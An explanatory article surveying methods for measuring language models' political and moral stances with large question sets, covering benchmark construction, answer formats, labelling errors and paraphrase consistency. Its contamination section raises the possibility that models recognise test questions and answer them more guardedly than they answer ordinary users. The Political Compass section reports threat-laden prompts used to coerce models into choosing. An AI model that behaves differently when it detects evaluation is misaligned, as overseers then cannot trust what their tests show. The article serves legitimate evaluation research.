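# Measuring language model opinions and value consistency with large question sets

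## What it means to measure a model's opinions

A large language model writes text by predicting what comes next, one fragment at a time. When someone asks it about abortion, taxation or animal rights, its answer often favors one side. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure these leanings on a large scale. They give a model hundreds, thousands or even millions of value-laden prompts, label each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral toward some subject, and average the labels. They also check whether the answers stay consistent when the prompts are reworded.

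The reasons for measuring a model's opinions are mostly practical. Millions of people use these models to help them write, and *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a popular model that tends to write negatively about AI regulation whenever a user brings it up. Such a tendency could plausibly shift users' opinions and eventually public opinion. People need to measure it before they can correct it, or even debate whether it needs correcting.

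### Expressed stance and belief

These measurements record an expressed stance, meaning the position a model's answer takes on a topic under stated conditions. Those conditions include the exact prompt, the answer format, the model version, and any system prompt (standing instructions that a service's operator places before the conversation), and changing any of them may change the stance. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked an assistant model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. It picked "Depends on the situation", then added that as an AI system it does not make moral judgments or hold personal beliefs on such issues. A scorer who keeps only the chosen letter records a position and misses the disclaimer. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, the same model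 picked "Morally unacceptable".

Developers deliberately shape how models answer opinion questions. In its published guidance, the AI company Anthropic asks its Claude models to be even-handed on political and social topics and generally to avoid unsolicited political opinions. A neutral answer about euthanasia from Claude may therefore reflect a trained policy more than any underlying lean. Anthropic also lets operators, who build products with Claude, change this default, so the same model could answer differently in another company's product.

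Whether a model believes anything is a separate question. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, explicitly set it aside and ask only whether a model's answers agree with one another. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, use the phrase "LM opinions" for brevity, but hold that the models reflect the opinions of the humans who helped make them. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, speak of beliefs in a functional sense, in which a model believes something to the extent that treating it as a believer helps explain and predict its behaviour.

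In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a model's values as a latent and stable preference structure. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and conclude that models have such values. The answers of the more advanced models cluster tightly, often more tightly than those of any national group of people in the comparison. But tight clustering shows only that a stance recurs, and a developer's policy on how to talk about values would also produce it.

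*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) proposes a test for whether a model's answers reflect an underlying belief. Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases in each of three domains, such as patients who might have kidney disease, and gave models 16 prompts about each case. Some prompts asked for a probability, some asked for a yes-or-no decision, and some offered a bet. They then fitted a statistical model in which one number per case, the degree of belief, drives all 16 answers, and checked whether the number inferred from some of the answers predicted the rest. For the most capable models, it put the held-out answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, and for weaker models it did much worse. The result does not transfer directly to values, because all the cases concerned facts, such as whether a patient has a disease, and no fact of that kind settles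 whether euthanasia is acceptable. Smolin and Wilder also leave the philosophical dispute open. The same reasoning still applies to values, since a score for a model's view of euthanasia is more useful than a record of past outputs if it predicts the model's answers to new prompts.

Moore and colleagues assume that having a value requires consistency. In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), Jared Moore says that when we call a person biased, we expect them to behave similarly in a variety of circumstances, and that nobody had established that language models do so. If a model supports euthanasia in one wording of a question and opposes it in the next, "the model supports euthanasia" describes only its answer to the first wording.

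A model can consistently hold values it would be better off without, so Moore and colleagues do not treat consistency as sufficient for good behaviour toward users. A model can also be perfectly consistent without having any discernible stance, if it gives "yes" and "no" equal probability on every question. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, make the same distinction using terms from psychological testing, where reliability (repeated measurements agree) is necessary for validity (the test measures what its makers claim) but does not guarantee it. On contested topics, Moore and colleagues would often prefer a model to represent a range of ideas rather than be perfectly consistent.

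### Topic, question, paraphrase, repeat

A large question set has four levels, and most of the mistakes in reading one come from mixing them up.

| Level | Example | How the answers should relate |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Euthanasia | One score sums up all the answers below it |
| Question | "Is euthanasia morally acceptable?" and "Should euthanasia be legal?" | They may reasonably differ |
| Paraphrase | "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" | Same answer as the original wording |
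| Repeat | Exactly the same prompt, sent again | Any difference comes from chance in the model's sampling |

A model is inconsistent if it gives different answers to two paraphrases of the same question. It can say that euthanasia is wrong and still oppose a ban without being inconsistent, because a person can hold both views.

To get a topic score, the researcher first translates every answer into a stance toward the topic. "Yes" to "Should euthanasia be legal?" counts as support, while "yes" to "Should doctors who perform euthanasia go to prison?" counts as opposition. Support is scored as 1, neutrality as 0.5 and opposition as 0, and the topic score is the average over all questions, paraphrases and repeats. A model can score 0.5 by declining to take sides every time, by always calling euthanasia acceptable but always opposing its legalisation, by changing sides with the wording, or by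 answering at random. The researcher can distinguish these cases only by checking how much the answers vary between questions, between paraphrases and between repeats.

Deciding whether a rewording is a paraphrase or a different question takes judgement. Moore and colleagues removed a rewording about whether offering undocumented immigrants a route to citizenship is the government's *responsibility*, because the original was only about whether the government *should* offer one. A paraphrase also has to fit the same answer options. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol received the incomplete stem of a survey question without its options and wrote five versions that did not fit them. When it received the options too, all five versions fit.

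Measuring a model's sensitivity to paraphrasing requires knowing how often its answers change when the same prompt is repeated. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers reworded the ethically loaded phrases in clinical dilemmas and had three leading models decide them. On average, fewer than 9% of decisions departed from the model's usual one after rewording, compared with about 3% when the identical prompt was repeated. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is not clear evidence of sensitivity to wording. Reversing the meaning of the phrases raised the rate sharply.

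Asking four questions about a topic, with five wordings of each question and five repeats of each wording, takes 100 model calls. Covering 300 topics this way takes 30,000 calls per model. The 100 answers on a topic provide less information than 100 independent answers would, because they all come from the same four questions. With a fixed number of calls, a researcher can cover many topics roughly or a few topics well, and most design problems in this field stem from that choice.

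### Formats, settings and kinds of model

In a *forced choice* format, the model must pick one of the listed answers. Scoring is easy, but the format cannot register a refusal. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) points out that a model that would tell a real user it has no opinions must still pick an answer, which is then recorded as a preference. *Open-ended answers* are free text, which is closer to what users see, but someone has to decide which side each answer takes. When there are thousands of answers, researchers usually give this task to a second language model, called a judge or *stance classifier*. The judge also makes errors, so researchers check it against human labels. Röttger and colleagues compared 13 candidate judges on 500 human-labelled answers before choosing one.

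When a question forces a choice between fixed answers, researchers can sometimes use a single call to measure how likely a model is to give each one. Before a model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and some systems let researchers read these *answer probabilities*. If the letter A stands for "yes" and gets 0.42, B stands for "no" and gets 0.18, and the rest goes to other continuations, rescaling the two letters to add up to 1 gives 0.70 for "yes" and 0.30 for "no". This distinguishes a model at 0.51 for "yes" from one at 0.99, although "yes" is the most likely answer for both. The method works only if the model would begin its reply with one of the letters, which Moore and colleagues verified.

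Without access to the probabilities, a researcher has to sample answers, and the results depend on *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of the next fragment. At temperature 1, the model draws from its own probabilities, so the example above yields "yes" about 70% of the time. At a temperature T, the model in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a temperature of 0.5 turns the 70% into about 84%. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely fragment, so repeating a prompt should add almost no information. Moore and colleagues sampled each prompt once at temperature zero, while Röttger and colleagues drew five answers per prompt at temperature 1.

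Researchers are losing that choice for some models. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature setting, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for Claude Sonnet 5. A researcher who studies these models through the service cannot set the temperature to zero and has to treat each answer as one draw among several possible ones. In two models that reason in writing before they answer, Smolin and Wilder found that about half of the variation in a model's probability estimates for a given case was associated with the reasoning text it had just written. Each repeat should therefore start again from the prompt so that the model generates new reasoning.

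Last, a *base model* has learned only to continue text, and a *fine-tuned model* is the same model after further training to act as an assistant. The public mostly uses fine-tuned models. Comparing the two shows where a stance may have come from. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave both versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B a questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The base model's score for "enticing" was slightly lower than people's scores usually are, but its other three scores were typical of people. The fine-tuned version scored significantly lower than the base model on those three. This is only one pair of models, but the result suggests that the later training caused the difference.

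### Three uses, three standards of precision

Researchers who want to describe one model topic by topic need each score to be precise enough to show which side of neutral the model is on. If a model scores 0.80 on euthanasia and the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 0.05, they can safely read the score as support.

Ranking models is harder. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error about 1.4 times as large as that of a single score, here 0.07, so scores of 0.80 and 0.72 don't settle which model ranks higher. Giving both models identical prompts helps, because part of the error then affects both scores alike and cancels. But models also tend to have similar scores, which makes the differences harder to detect. Nguyen and Ahmad asked twelve models ten survey questions. For each model and question, they added the spread across repeats to the spread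 across 30 system prompts that differed in tone and persona, then divided the sum by the spread between models. The noise exceeded the differences between models in 49 of 117 usable model-question pairs, or 42%. Adding the two spreads is a pessimistic way to combine them, so the 42% partly reflects that choice, but noise this common still makes a ranking unreliable.

Comparing models with people requires answers from people who were asked the same questions, which more model calls cannot supply. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had answers from 5,171 adults for one of their two questionnaires. The other has no human norms, so they could only compare models with one another on it. Human results also apply to the wording that people saw, and every paraphrase departs from that wording. Even with identical wording, Durmus and colleagues caution that the surveys were not designed with language models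 in mind and have limited validity for them.

### From borrowed surveys to purpose-built sets

The third use is the oldest. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues gave models 1,498 questions from American opinion polls, and Durmus and colleagues followed with 2,556 from two cross-national surveys. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that answers to a popular political questionnaire changed with small rewordings and with how strongly the prompt pushed the model to choose. They recommended making claims about particular settings rather than about a model's values in general. Khan (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, questioned the assumptions that a model's cultural leanings are stable and that its leanings on a few issues predict the rest. Meanwhile, researchers had begun writing question sets specifically for models. Moore and colleagues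 built a set of about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including paraphrases to measure consistency, and found large models more consistent than the critics had suggested. Röttger and colleagues then combined 212 political issues with thousands of real users' writing requests to make 2.49 million prompts.

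## Choosing the topics and writing the questions

A question set can measure a model's opinions only on the topics it covers. Researchers have taken topics from surveys of people, lists written by a language model, prompts typed by real users, and reference works such as Wikipedia. Each source leaves out some topics, and the gaps are easy to overlook because a missing topic gets no score.

### Where topics come from

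The Pew Research Center, the American pollster that wrote most of the borrowed questions, chooses topics by following public affairs to find issues that matter to the public, the media and policymakers. It tests draft questions in focus groups and interviews, and often asks an open-ended version first to learn which answers people give. Santurkar and colleagues relied on this work when they built their set from 15 Pew surveys. Durmus and colleagues took 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, which tracks people's beliefs around the world.

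The resulting coverage is uneven. One of the 15 Pew surveys dealt with guns, so the set has 73 questions on guns but only 4 on the justice system and 3 on the military. Some questions, such as how many of the guns in your home you keep loaded, make no sense for a language model. The surveys ran only in the United States and ended in 2021, but *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* still used them in October 2026. The World Values Survey also has gaps. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) lists the survey's 19 moral topics, which range from fare-dodging and bribery to euthanasia and the death penalty, and none concerns animals, technology or the environment.

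A language model can quickly list topics for any country, but the list reflects the model's assumptions about what is typical. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write 2,000 questions about contested American issues and label the wording of each as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They wanted the questions to sound like those of ordinary users and encouraged politically loaded language, but the questions still reflect a model's assumptions about what ordinary users ask. Giving the model outside material helps with this, but can make the questions repetitive. For *Delving into Multilingual Ethical Bias* (2025), researchers collected news from Human Rights Watch under 17 topics and had a model write questions from it. Many of the questions were nearly alike because the news articles followed recurring patterns.

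Real users' prompts show what people ask chatbots, but researchers only see the conversations they can obtain, and they filter these heavily. *More Is Not More* (2026) takes its 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models that users allowed researchers to keep in return for free access. Automatic filters picked out English questions that invite an opinion, and the author then chose the final 100 by hand, deliberately including few narrow requests for recommendations. The topics therefore come from real users, but the author's selection determined how often each one appears.

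Reference works cover far more disputes, including obscure ones, than any survey does. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) drew about 115,000 issues from English Wikipedia. A set built this way can include only issues that Wikipedia's editors have written about, and further selection narrows the range. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) chose topics partly by the quality rating of their Wikipedia articles, and acknowledges that this excluded niche topics. For some countries, the researchers choosing the topics were also outsiders.

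The answer format also removes topics, whatever the source of the questions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) started from 462 prompts used in a British experiment on group deliberation and kept the 301 whose questions begin with "Should". It dropped questions such as "More schools or more hospitals?", which have no yes-or-no answer. Much of politics consists of such trade-offs, so a set of yes-or-no questions will underrepresent them. Models' refusals can remove topics too. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) uses 47 value-laden questions from the European Social Survey, but its main analysis leaves out any question that at least one model refused to answer. The excluded questions include the two that people most often declined to answer: where they stand between left and right, and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work.

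### ValueConsistency: a model writes the set

Moore and colleagues wanted a method that others could extend to new topics with little manual work. They had GPT-4 write almost everything in their set, which they named ValueConsistency, in five steps:

1. They asked GPT-4 for controversial topics in the United States, China, Germany and Japan, each in the country's main language, with a short description of each topic. They then asked for uncontroversial topics in the same way.
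2. For each topic, GPT-4 wrote questions with two possible answers, one expressing support for the topic and the other opposition.
3. GPT-4 listed the possible answers to each question and labelled them "supports", "opposes" or "neutral".
4. GPT-4 reworded each question, under instructions to keep the same answer options and not to push toward any answer.
5. GPT-4 translated the controversial American questions into the other three languages, and the controversial questions from the other countries into English.

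The controversial topics for China include the college entrance exam and the one-child policy, and the uncontroversial ones include pandas and tea culture. For Japan, GPT-4 listed hosting the Olympics as controversial and sushi as uncontroversial.

The set has 8,005 questions on 335 topics, but these totals count every paraphrase as a question and every translation of a topic as a new topic. Without translations, it has 180 topics and 760 distinct questions, which are worded in 3,793 ways. On average, a topic has 4.3 questions and a question has 5.4 paraphrases. The number of distinct questions is the better measure of how thoroughly the set covers a topic such as euthanasia, which has five.

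Two authors read all the topics, questions and answers, using English translations where necessary. They deleted 97 of the 857 questions (11%), mostly because these were too vague or did not fit their topic. In another 65, they corrected which answer counted as support. Of these, 59 were on controversial topics, where GPT-4 had mislabelled about one question in eight. If these labels were left uncorrected, a supporter would be counted as an opponent, so anyone building a question set who has no time to read everything should at least check which answers are labelled as support.

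The paraphrases did much better on one check than on the other. Moore and colleagues read the English ones themselves and removed only 3 of 657 on controversial topics and none of 396 on uncontroversial ones. For the other languages, they showed bilingual annotators all the paraphrases of a question and asked whether they all meant the same thing. The annotators said yes for 389 of 562 questions (69%). Moore and colleagues report that this is significantly better than chance, but chance here means 50%, which is a very low standard for paraphrases. The results differ partly because one odd wording is enough to fail a whole group. If each of five wordings had a 7% chance of seeming different, about 70% of the groups would pass. Still, 7% is far more than they found in English. Careless annotators may explain some of the remaining difference, as may worse paraphrases in Chinese, German and Japanese.

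Annotators also judged whether the topics were controversial. They agreed with GPT-4 on 76 of the 99 topics it had labeled controversial, but they also found 37 of the 81 "uncontroversial" topics controversial. In Japan and the United States, they found more than half of the "uncontroversial" topics controversial. GPT-4's labels are therefore useful for comparing the two groups of topics on average, but unreliable for any single topic.

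### IssueBench: users supply the topics and the wording

Röttger and colleagues wanted prompts that resemble what people type when they ask a model for help with writing. They began with 1.77 million opening prompts from five collections of conversations. The two largest collections, LMSYS and WildChat, supplied over 90% of these. Simple filters removed non-English prompts, duplicates, very short and very long prompts, and anything about programming, which left 408,100 prompts.

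GPT-4 then classified these by whether they concerned a political issue, broadly defined as any matter of public debate or collective decision. Its accuracy was 94.7% on 1,000 prompts that people had labelled. It kept 32,100 prompts, or 7.9%. The annotators had marked 15.5% of their sample as relevant or borderline, so GPT-4 probably discarded many of the borderline ones.

To find the topics in these prompts, a program converted each prompt into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that prompts with similar meanings got similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then looked for groups of at least 15 similar prompts, so an issue that only a dozen users had raised could not become a topic, however important it was. The algorithm found 396 groups and left 39% of the prompts ungrouped.

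The researchers reviewed the groups by hand and removed 94 that were near-identical spam, 44 that shared a format instead of an issue (such as requests for grammar correction), 39 that were very toxic and 6 that asked for forecasts. They took one issue from each of the remaining 212 groups. The issues include 15 historical events, such as the Yugoslav Wars, 14 topics in digital technology, and 25 crimes or hateful ideologies on which most people would want a model to take a side. Röttger and colleagues did not aim to represent any particular country or culture, so the set shouldn't be read as a list of what matters most in the politics of the United States or any other country.

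The wording came from the same users. GPT-4 identified 8,700 of the relevant prompts as requests for writing help, and four graduate students replaced the issue in each with a blank. They removed words that favored one side but kept spelling mistakes and other quirks. One user's request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about", followed by the blank. This produced 3,916 different templates. Each issue has three framings: neutral ("capitalism"), positive ("capitalism being good") and negative ("capitalism being bad"). Multiplying 212 issues by 3 framings and 3,916 templates gives 2,490,576 prompts.

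Every IssueBench template is a request for a text about an issue. The templates aren't strict paraphrases, because a model can reasonably treat the same issue differently in an essay and in a rap, but they also don't pose distinct questions about the issue. IssueBench therefore measures very thoroughly how a model writes about "the ethics of abortion", but it doesn't separate the model's view of the law from its view of whether abortion is moral, as a few well-chosen questions could.

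### VAL-Bench: an encyclopedia supplies the disputes

Gupta and colleagues built *paired prompts*, which instruct a model to argue for opposite sides of the same issue. They searched Wikipedia for sections with titles such as "Criticism", "Controversies", "Lawsuits" or "Boycott". They used Google's model Gemma 3 27B to classify whether people disagreed about the issue in each section because of different values or interests, and to rate how widely known the issue was from 1 to 5. They then used it to generate two prompts for each remaining section, both starting with "Explain why", which produced 114,745 pairs.

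In one pair, the first prompt asks the model why it believes sweatshops are a net negative for workers, and the second asks why it believes they are a necessary and even beneficial part of economic development. Because both prompts presuppose a position, they are a good way to test whether a model goes along with whichever side the user takes. But they don't ask the model where it stands, so they don't yield a topic score the way neutral questions do.

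The set covers far more issues than the other two, but most are small. In the part that Gupta and colleagues used for testing, Gemma rated 95% of the issues 3 or 4, which covers regional disputes through national debates. It rated fewer than 1% of them 5, the level for major issues facing society as a whole. Issues lower on the scale include a boycott of a high school cafeteria and a dispute about who deserves credit for a discovery in physiology. Several of the listed examples, including sexual allegations against a pop musician, are mainly disputes about what happened, so a model that changes its answer on them may be inconsistent about facts rather than values.

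Gupta and colleagues report human annotation for the judge that compares the answers, but not for the prompts. This matters because Gemma selected the issues, wrote the prompts and also served as the judge. If it gets a dispute wrong in the prompts, it may repeat the mistake when it judges the answers. Even the example that Gemma received as a guide is imperfect. One of its two prompts about horse meat asks what steps "you" take to ensure the animals' welfare, as if the model were a horse breeder, and the other prompt has no counterpart to this. Anyone who wants to use the set for a particular topic should read a sample of the pairs first.

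### Checks before the first model call

All three sets contain flaws that a careful reader can find in an afternoon, and finding them before running any models wastes much less work than finding them afterwards.

A question set that covers many countries may still support few comparisons between them. For *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024), researchers wanted to compare models with seven countries, but only 245 of the 2,556 questions they took from Durmus and colleagues had answers from all seven. *EvalMORAAL* reaches 64 countries by combining the World Values Survey with a Pew survey, but only 30 of them appear in both surveys. A table of topics against countries will show these gaps.

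A question may also distinguish poorly between groups even when it has answers from all of them. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* kept questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans fell on opposite sides of the midpoint. On many of these questions, the two parties' answers were distributed similarly. For example, a 52–48 split in one party and a 48–52 split in the other meet the criterion, but matching one of them is weak evidence of whose opinions a model reflects.

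Near-duplicate questions give one aspect of a topic double weight and make the model look more consistent than it is. In ValueConsistency, one question is whether religious freedom deserves protection even if that leads to discrimination, and another is whether protecting it is more important than preventing discrimination. Wordings can also be redundant. Röttger and colleagues reduced their 3,916 templates to 2,475 by ignoring punctuation and capital letters and merging templates with nearly the same spelling, then drew 1,000 of these for their experiments. Matching by spelling catches only the obvious cases, so for questions it is better to compare embeddings and then read the closest pairs.

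Some questions don't fit their topic. Moore and colleagues deleted the topic "Education Reform", which included one question on whether the American education system needs significant reform and another on whether standardised tests measure students' abilities well. Knowing a person's answer to one barely helps predict their answer to the other, and "reform" could mean more testing or less. Moore and colleagues also wrote an automatic check, in which a model decides whether someone who had read only the question would know that it was about the topic. This catches off-topic questions, but not those that are about the topic without measuring support for it. They removed one such question, which asked whether women's rights are adequately protected in your country, because a firm supporter of women's rights could answer either way.

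They kept a question on whether legal euthanasia could be misused, which has the same defect. Many people who support legal euthanasia would say yes and add that safeguards can limit the risk. A useful test is to give each question to a few people who say they support the topic and a few who say they oppose it. If the two groups answer alike, the question doesn't measure the stance.

The builder should also write down what "support" means for each topic. The meaning is obvious for euthanasia but not for "Police Brutality", another topic in ValueConsistency. Nobody is likely to be in favor of police brutality, and the questions concern how serious the problem is and whether to regulate the police more strictly. Renaming the topic "stricter regulation of the police" would settle which answers count as support and make it clear that the question about media exaggeration belongs elsewhere.

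When a paraphrase changes a question's meaning, the cause is usually a small change in the verb. ValueConsistency has a question on whether businesses should have the right to turn away LGBTQ+ customers for religious reasons. One of its paraphrases starts "Can businesses refuse service", which a model could take as a question about current law. Another group of paraphrases variously asks whether censorship for national security is "appropriate", "permissible" or something governments should be "allowed" to do. A person might well find censorship inappropriate and still think it should be allowed. Censorship was among the topics on which models' answers varied most between paraphrases, and some of that variation may come from these differences in meaning. It helps to have someone other than the writer compare each paraphrase with the original and ask whether any reasonable person could answer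 the two differently.

**Too many questions where "yes" means support.** Some models tend to say yes regardless of the question, which raises the score of any topic whose questions mostly treat "yes" as support. In ValueConsistency as a whole, "yes" means support for 70% of the questions. The share varies a good deal between its parts:

| Country and language | Controversial topics | "Yes" means support | Uncontroversial topics | "Yes" means support |
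|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 28 | 65% | 20 | 94% |
| China, Chinese | 22 | 64% | 23 | 95% |
| Germany, German | 28 | 64% | 18 | 91% |
| Japan, Japanese | 21 | 82% | 20 | 98% |

A model that answered yes to every question would appear to favor uncontroversial American topics (0.94) over controversial ones (0.65), even if it had no view on either.

The averages also hide differences between individual topics. In the English set, "yes" appears to mean support in all four questions on women's rights, but in only three of the five on euthanasia. A model that always answers yes would therefore look perfectly consistent on women's rights and badly inconsistent on euthanasia. Moore and colleagues use these two topics to illustrate high and low consistency. Their models were certainly not all answering yes to everything, but the contrast would be more convincing if both topics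 had the same balance. With four questions per topic, a builder can write two where "yes" means support and two where it means opposition. This is harder for uncontroversial topics, because few people would naturally ask a negative question such as whether Mount Fuji is overrated.

Computing the share for each part of the set also exposes labelling errors. The American controversial questions have a share of 65% in English, German and Japanese, but 35% in Chinese. Translation should not change whether "yes" means support, and swapping all the labels would turn 65% into exactly 35%. A researcher who uses the Chinese version should check the labels first, since reversed labels would turn a score of 0.8 into 0.2.

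### Survey wording or new wording

Taking a question word for word from a survey gives the researcher thousands of human answers to compare with the model's. The pollster has also tested the wording, although those tests do not fully apply to a model. Santurkar and colleagues had to rewrite questions that referred back to earlier ones, turn list items into full questions, and drop questions whose text depended on a previous answer. Pew warns that earlier questions in a survey can influence later answers, but researchers usually give a model each question alone.

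The drawback is that the surveys may be in the models' training data. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four well-known psychological questionnaires about personality, values and morality. They hid the most informative word in each statement and asked the models to fill it in. The models succeeded 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time. Nearly all the models could also identify which trait a statement was meant to measure. When told to answer in a way that would produce a particular score, GPT-5 missed it by 0.1 points on average, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7.

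These results are weaker evidence of memorisation than they appear. A good model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and Han and colleagues had no comparable model that had never seen the questionnaires to test against. In a harder test, models had to reproduce a statement from its number alone. The average model came no closer to the original than a general description of the trait did, though GPT-5 came clearly closer. Reaching a target score on request shows only that a model can adjust its answers, and Han and colleagues leave open whether models do so when nobody asks.

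This problem probably affects opinion polls less than it affects personality tests. A poll question about gun laws has no hidden trait for the model to recognise and no scoring key to learn. However, a model may have read the published results and could repeat the majority's answer. It may also have learned to recognise the style of test questions, and answer them more guardedly than it would answer an ordinary user.

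Newly written questions avoid at least the problems tied to exact phrases, and they let the researcher cover topics that no pollster has asked about. But they come without human answers. Röttger and colleagues could match only 20 of their 212 issues to questions on a public voting website. Moore and colleagues collected their own answers, paying 165 online workers a dollar each to respond to some of the American questions. That was enough to compare how consistent people and models are, but such a small group of volunteers can't represent the American public.

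Researchers lose little by writing new questions if they only want to describe a model or compare several models with one another, but to compare models with people, they must keep the survey's original wording for at least part of the set. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) combines the two approaches. For each of 20 political issues, the researchers searched an archive of past polls and wrote a question very close to established wording. They also collected users' posts on the same issues, ranging in tone from neutral to angry, and edited them only lightly.

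Researchers can check whether familiarity with a survey affects a model's answers by asking it both the original question and several new paraphrases. If its answers to the paraphrases agree with one another but differ from its answer to the original, the model may be reacting to a question it has seen before. A single question can show this pattern by chance, so it has to hold across many questions.

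## Putting the questions and scoring the answers

A researcher can measure a model's stance on euthanasia by reading the probability it assigns to "yes", asking for a one-word answer or a paragraph, or requesting a blog post about euthanasia without posing the question. These formats can give different scores for the same model because each is prone to different errors.

### Four answer formats

Reading answer probabilities takes the fewest calls, but many commercial services don't provide them, and others provide them only for the few most likely tokens. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) could see only the top five probabilities for OpenAI's models and had to estimate the rest.

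A bigger problem is that a fine-tuned model may not begin its reply with a letter. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, took 414 opinion questions from Santurkar and colleagues' set and compared each model's most probable letter with the answer it then wrote. The two differed up to 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and about 13% of the time for the largest. Many of the mismatches were refusals, since a model always ranks the letters, even when it is about to write that it can't answer. Showing the model a sample question with the answer "C" made things worse. The largest Llama 2 model then had C as its most probable letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. Newer models may follow the format better, and reading a few dozen written answers first is an easy way to check.

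Forced choice also works with written answers, which any service provides. In *Survey Response Generation* (2025), Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues compared eight ways of getting a fixed answer from ten open-weight models. They reversed the options, replaced letters with full text, and measured how well the answers agreed, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the largest models, reading the first letter's probability scored 0.27, using software to allow only valid options scored 0.74, and letting the model write freely and then classifying the text scored 0.76. The models were imitating individual survey respondents, so the figures may not carry over to a model's own stances, but they are still a good reason to prefer written answers when probabilities are also available.

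The result can also change with the temperature and with whether the model reasons before it answers. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) measured how far four small models were from the average answers of people in several countries. When one Mistral model reasoned first and its answers were sampled, its mean squared distance from Americans was 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. When it reasoned first but always chose the most likely token, the distance was 0.188, nearly three times the largest distance between any two countries in the comparison. Libovický recommends letting the model reason first and drawing dozens of samples.

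Open-ended answers leave room for conditions, balance and refusal. Writing tasks go further by measuring the stance of texts that a user might request. For IssueBench, Röttger and colleagues collected 3.18 million texts per model. They counted a model as having a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its responses took the same stance, which could be neutral. When the issues were worded neutrally, GPT-4o-mini had a clear tendency on 180 of the 212 issues. It was neutral on 69 of these and took a side on 111.

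*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) applied this approach to six newer models and 107 issues in the Swedish election. The GPT model had a clear tendency on 84 issues, and that tendency was neutral on 77 of them. On 50 issues, most of Grok's texts were entirely favorable. No model was mostly negative about any issue, which the study attributes partly to how it chose and worded its propositions.

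| Format | What one call gives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, answer probabilities | A probability for every option | May not match what the model would write |
| Forced choice, written answer | One option | Leaves no room for balance or refusal |
| Open-ended answer | A stance with its conditions and caveats | Someone has to classify it |
| Writing task | The stance of a text a user might request | Needs a classifier and many prompts per topic |

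### The Political Compass critique

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents pick one of four degrees of agreement, with no neutral option, and the site places them on a left–right axis and a libertarian–authoritarian axis. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger and colleagues found 12 papers that had given this test to language models by February 2024. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick an option, which one paper said gave the model the freedom to show its inherent biases.

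Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the propositions and the four options without telling them to pick one. Four models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant gave none for about a quarter of the propositions. Of 100 invalid answers that the researchers read, nearly all contained a statement that the model could not express an opinion, 63% gave arguments for both sides, 22% gave arguments for one side, and only 6% were outright refusals. None of the four options fit the balanced answers that models most often gave.

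The prompts varied in how hard they pushed the model to pick an answer. The mildest asked for only the label, and the strongest said that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The two GPT-4 models almost never complied with any version. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but mostly stopped when the prompts included threats. Wording also changed the answers of models that complied. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, moved its position on the political compass by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

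In the last experiment, two models had to write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear side. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in writing. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. It is more likely that the models agreed too readily in multiple choice, disagreed too readily in writing, or both, than that writing moved them to the right. Agreeing is the left-wing answer to some propositions and the right-wing answer to others, so a move to the right should have made the models start agreeing with some right-wing propositions.

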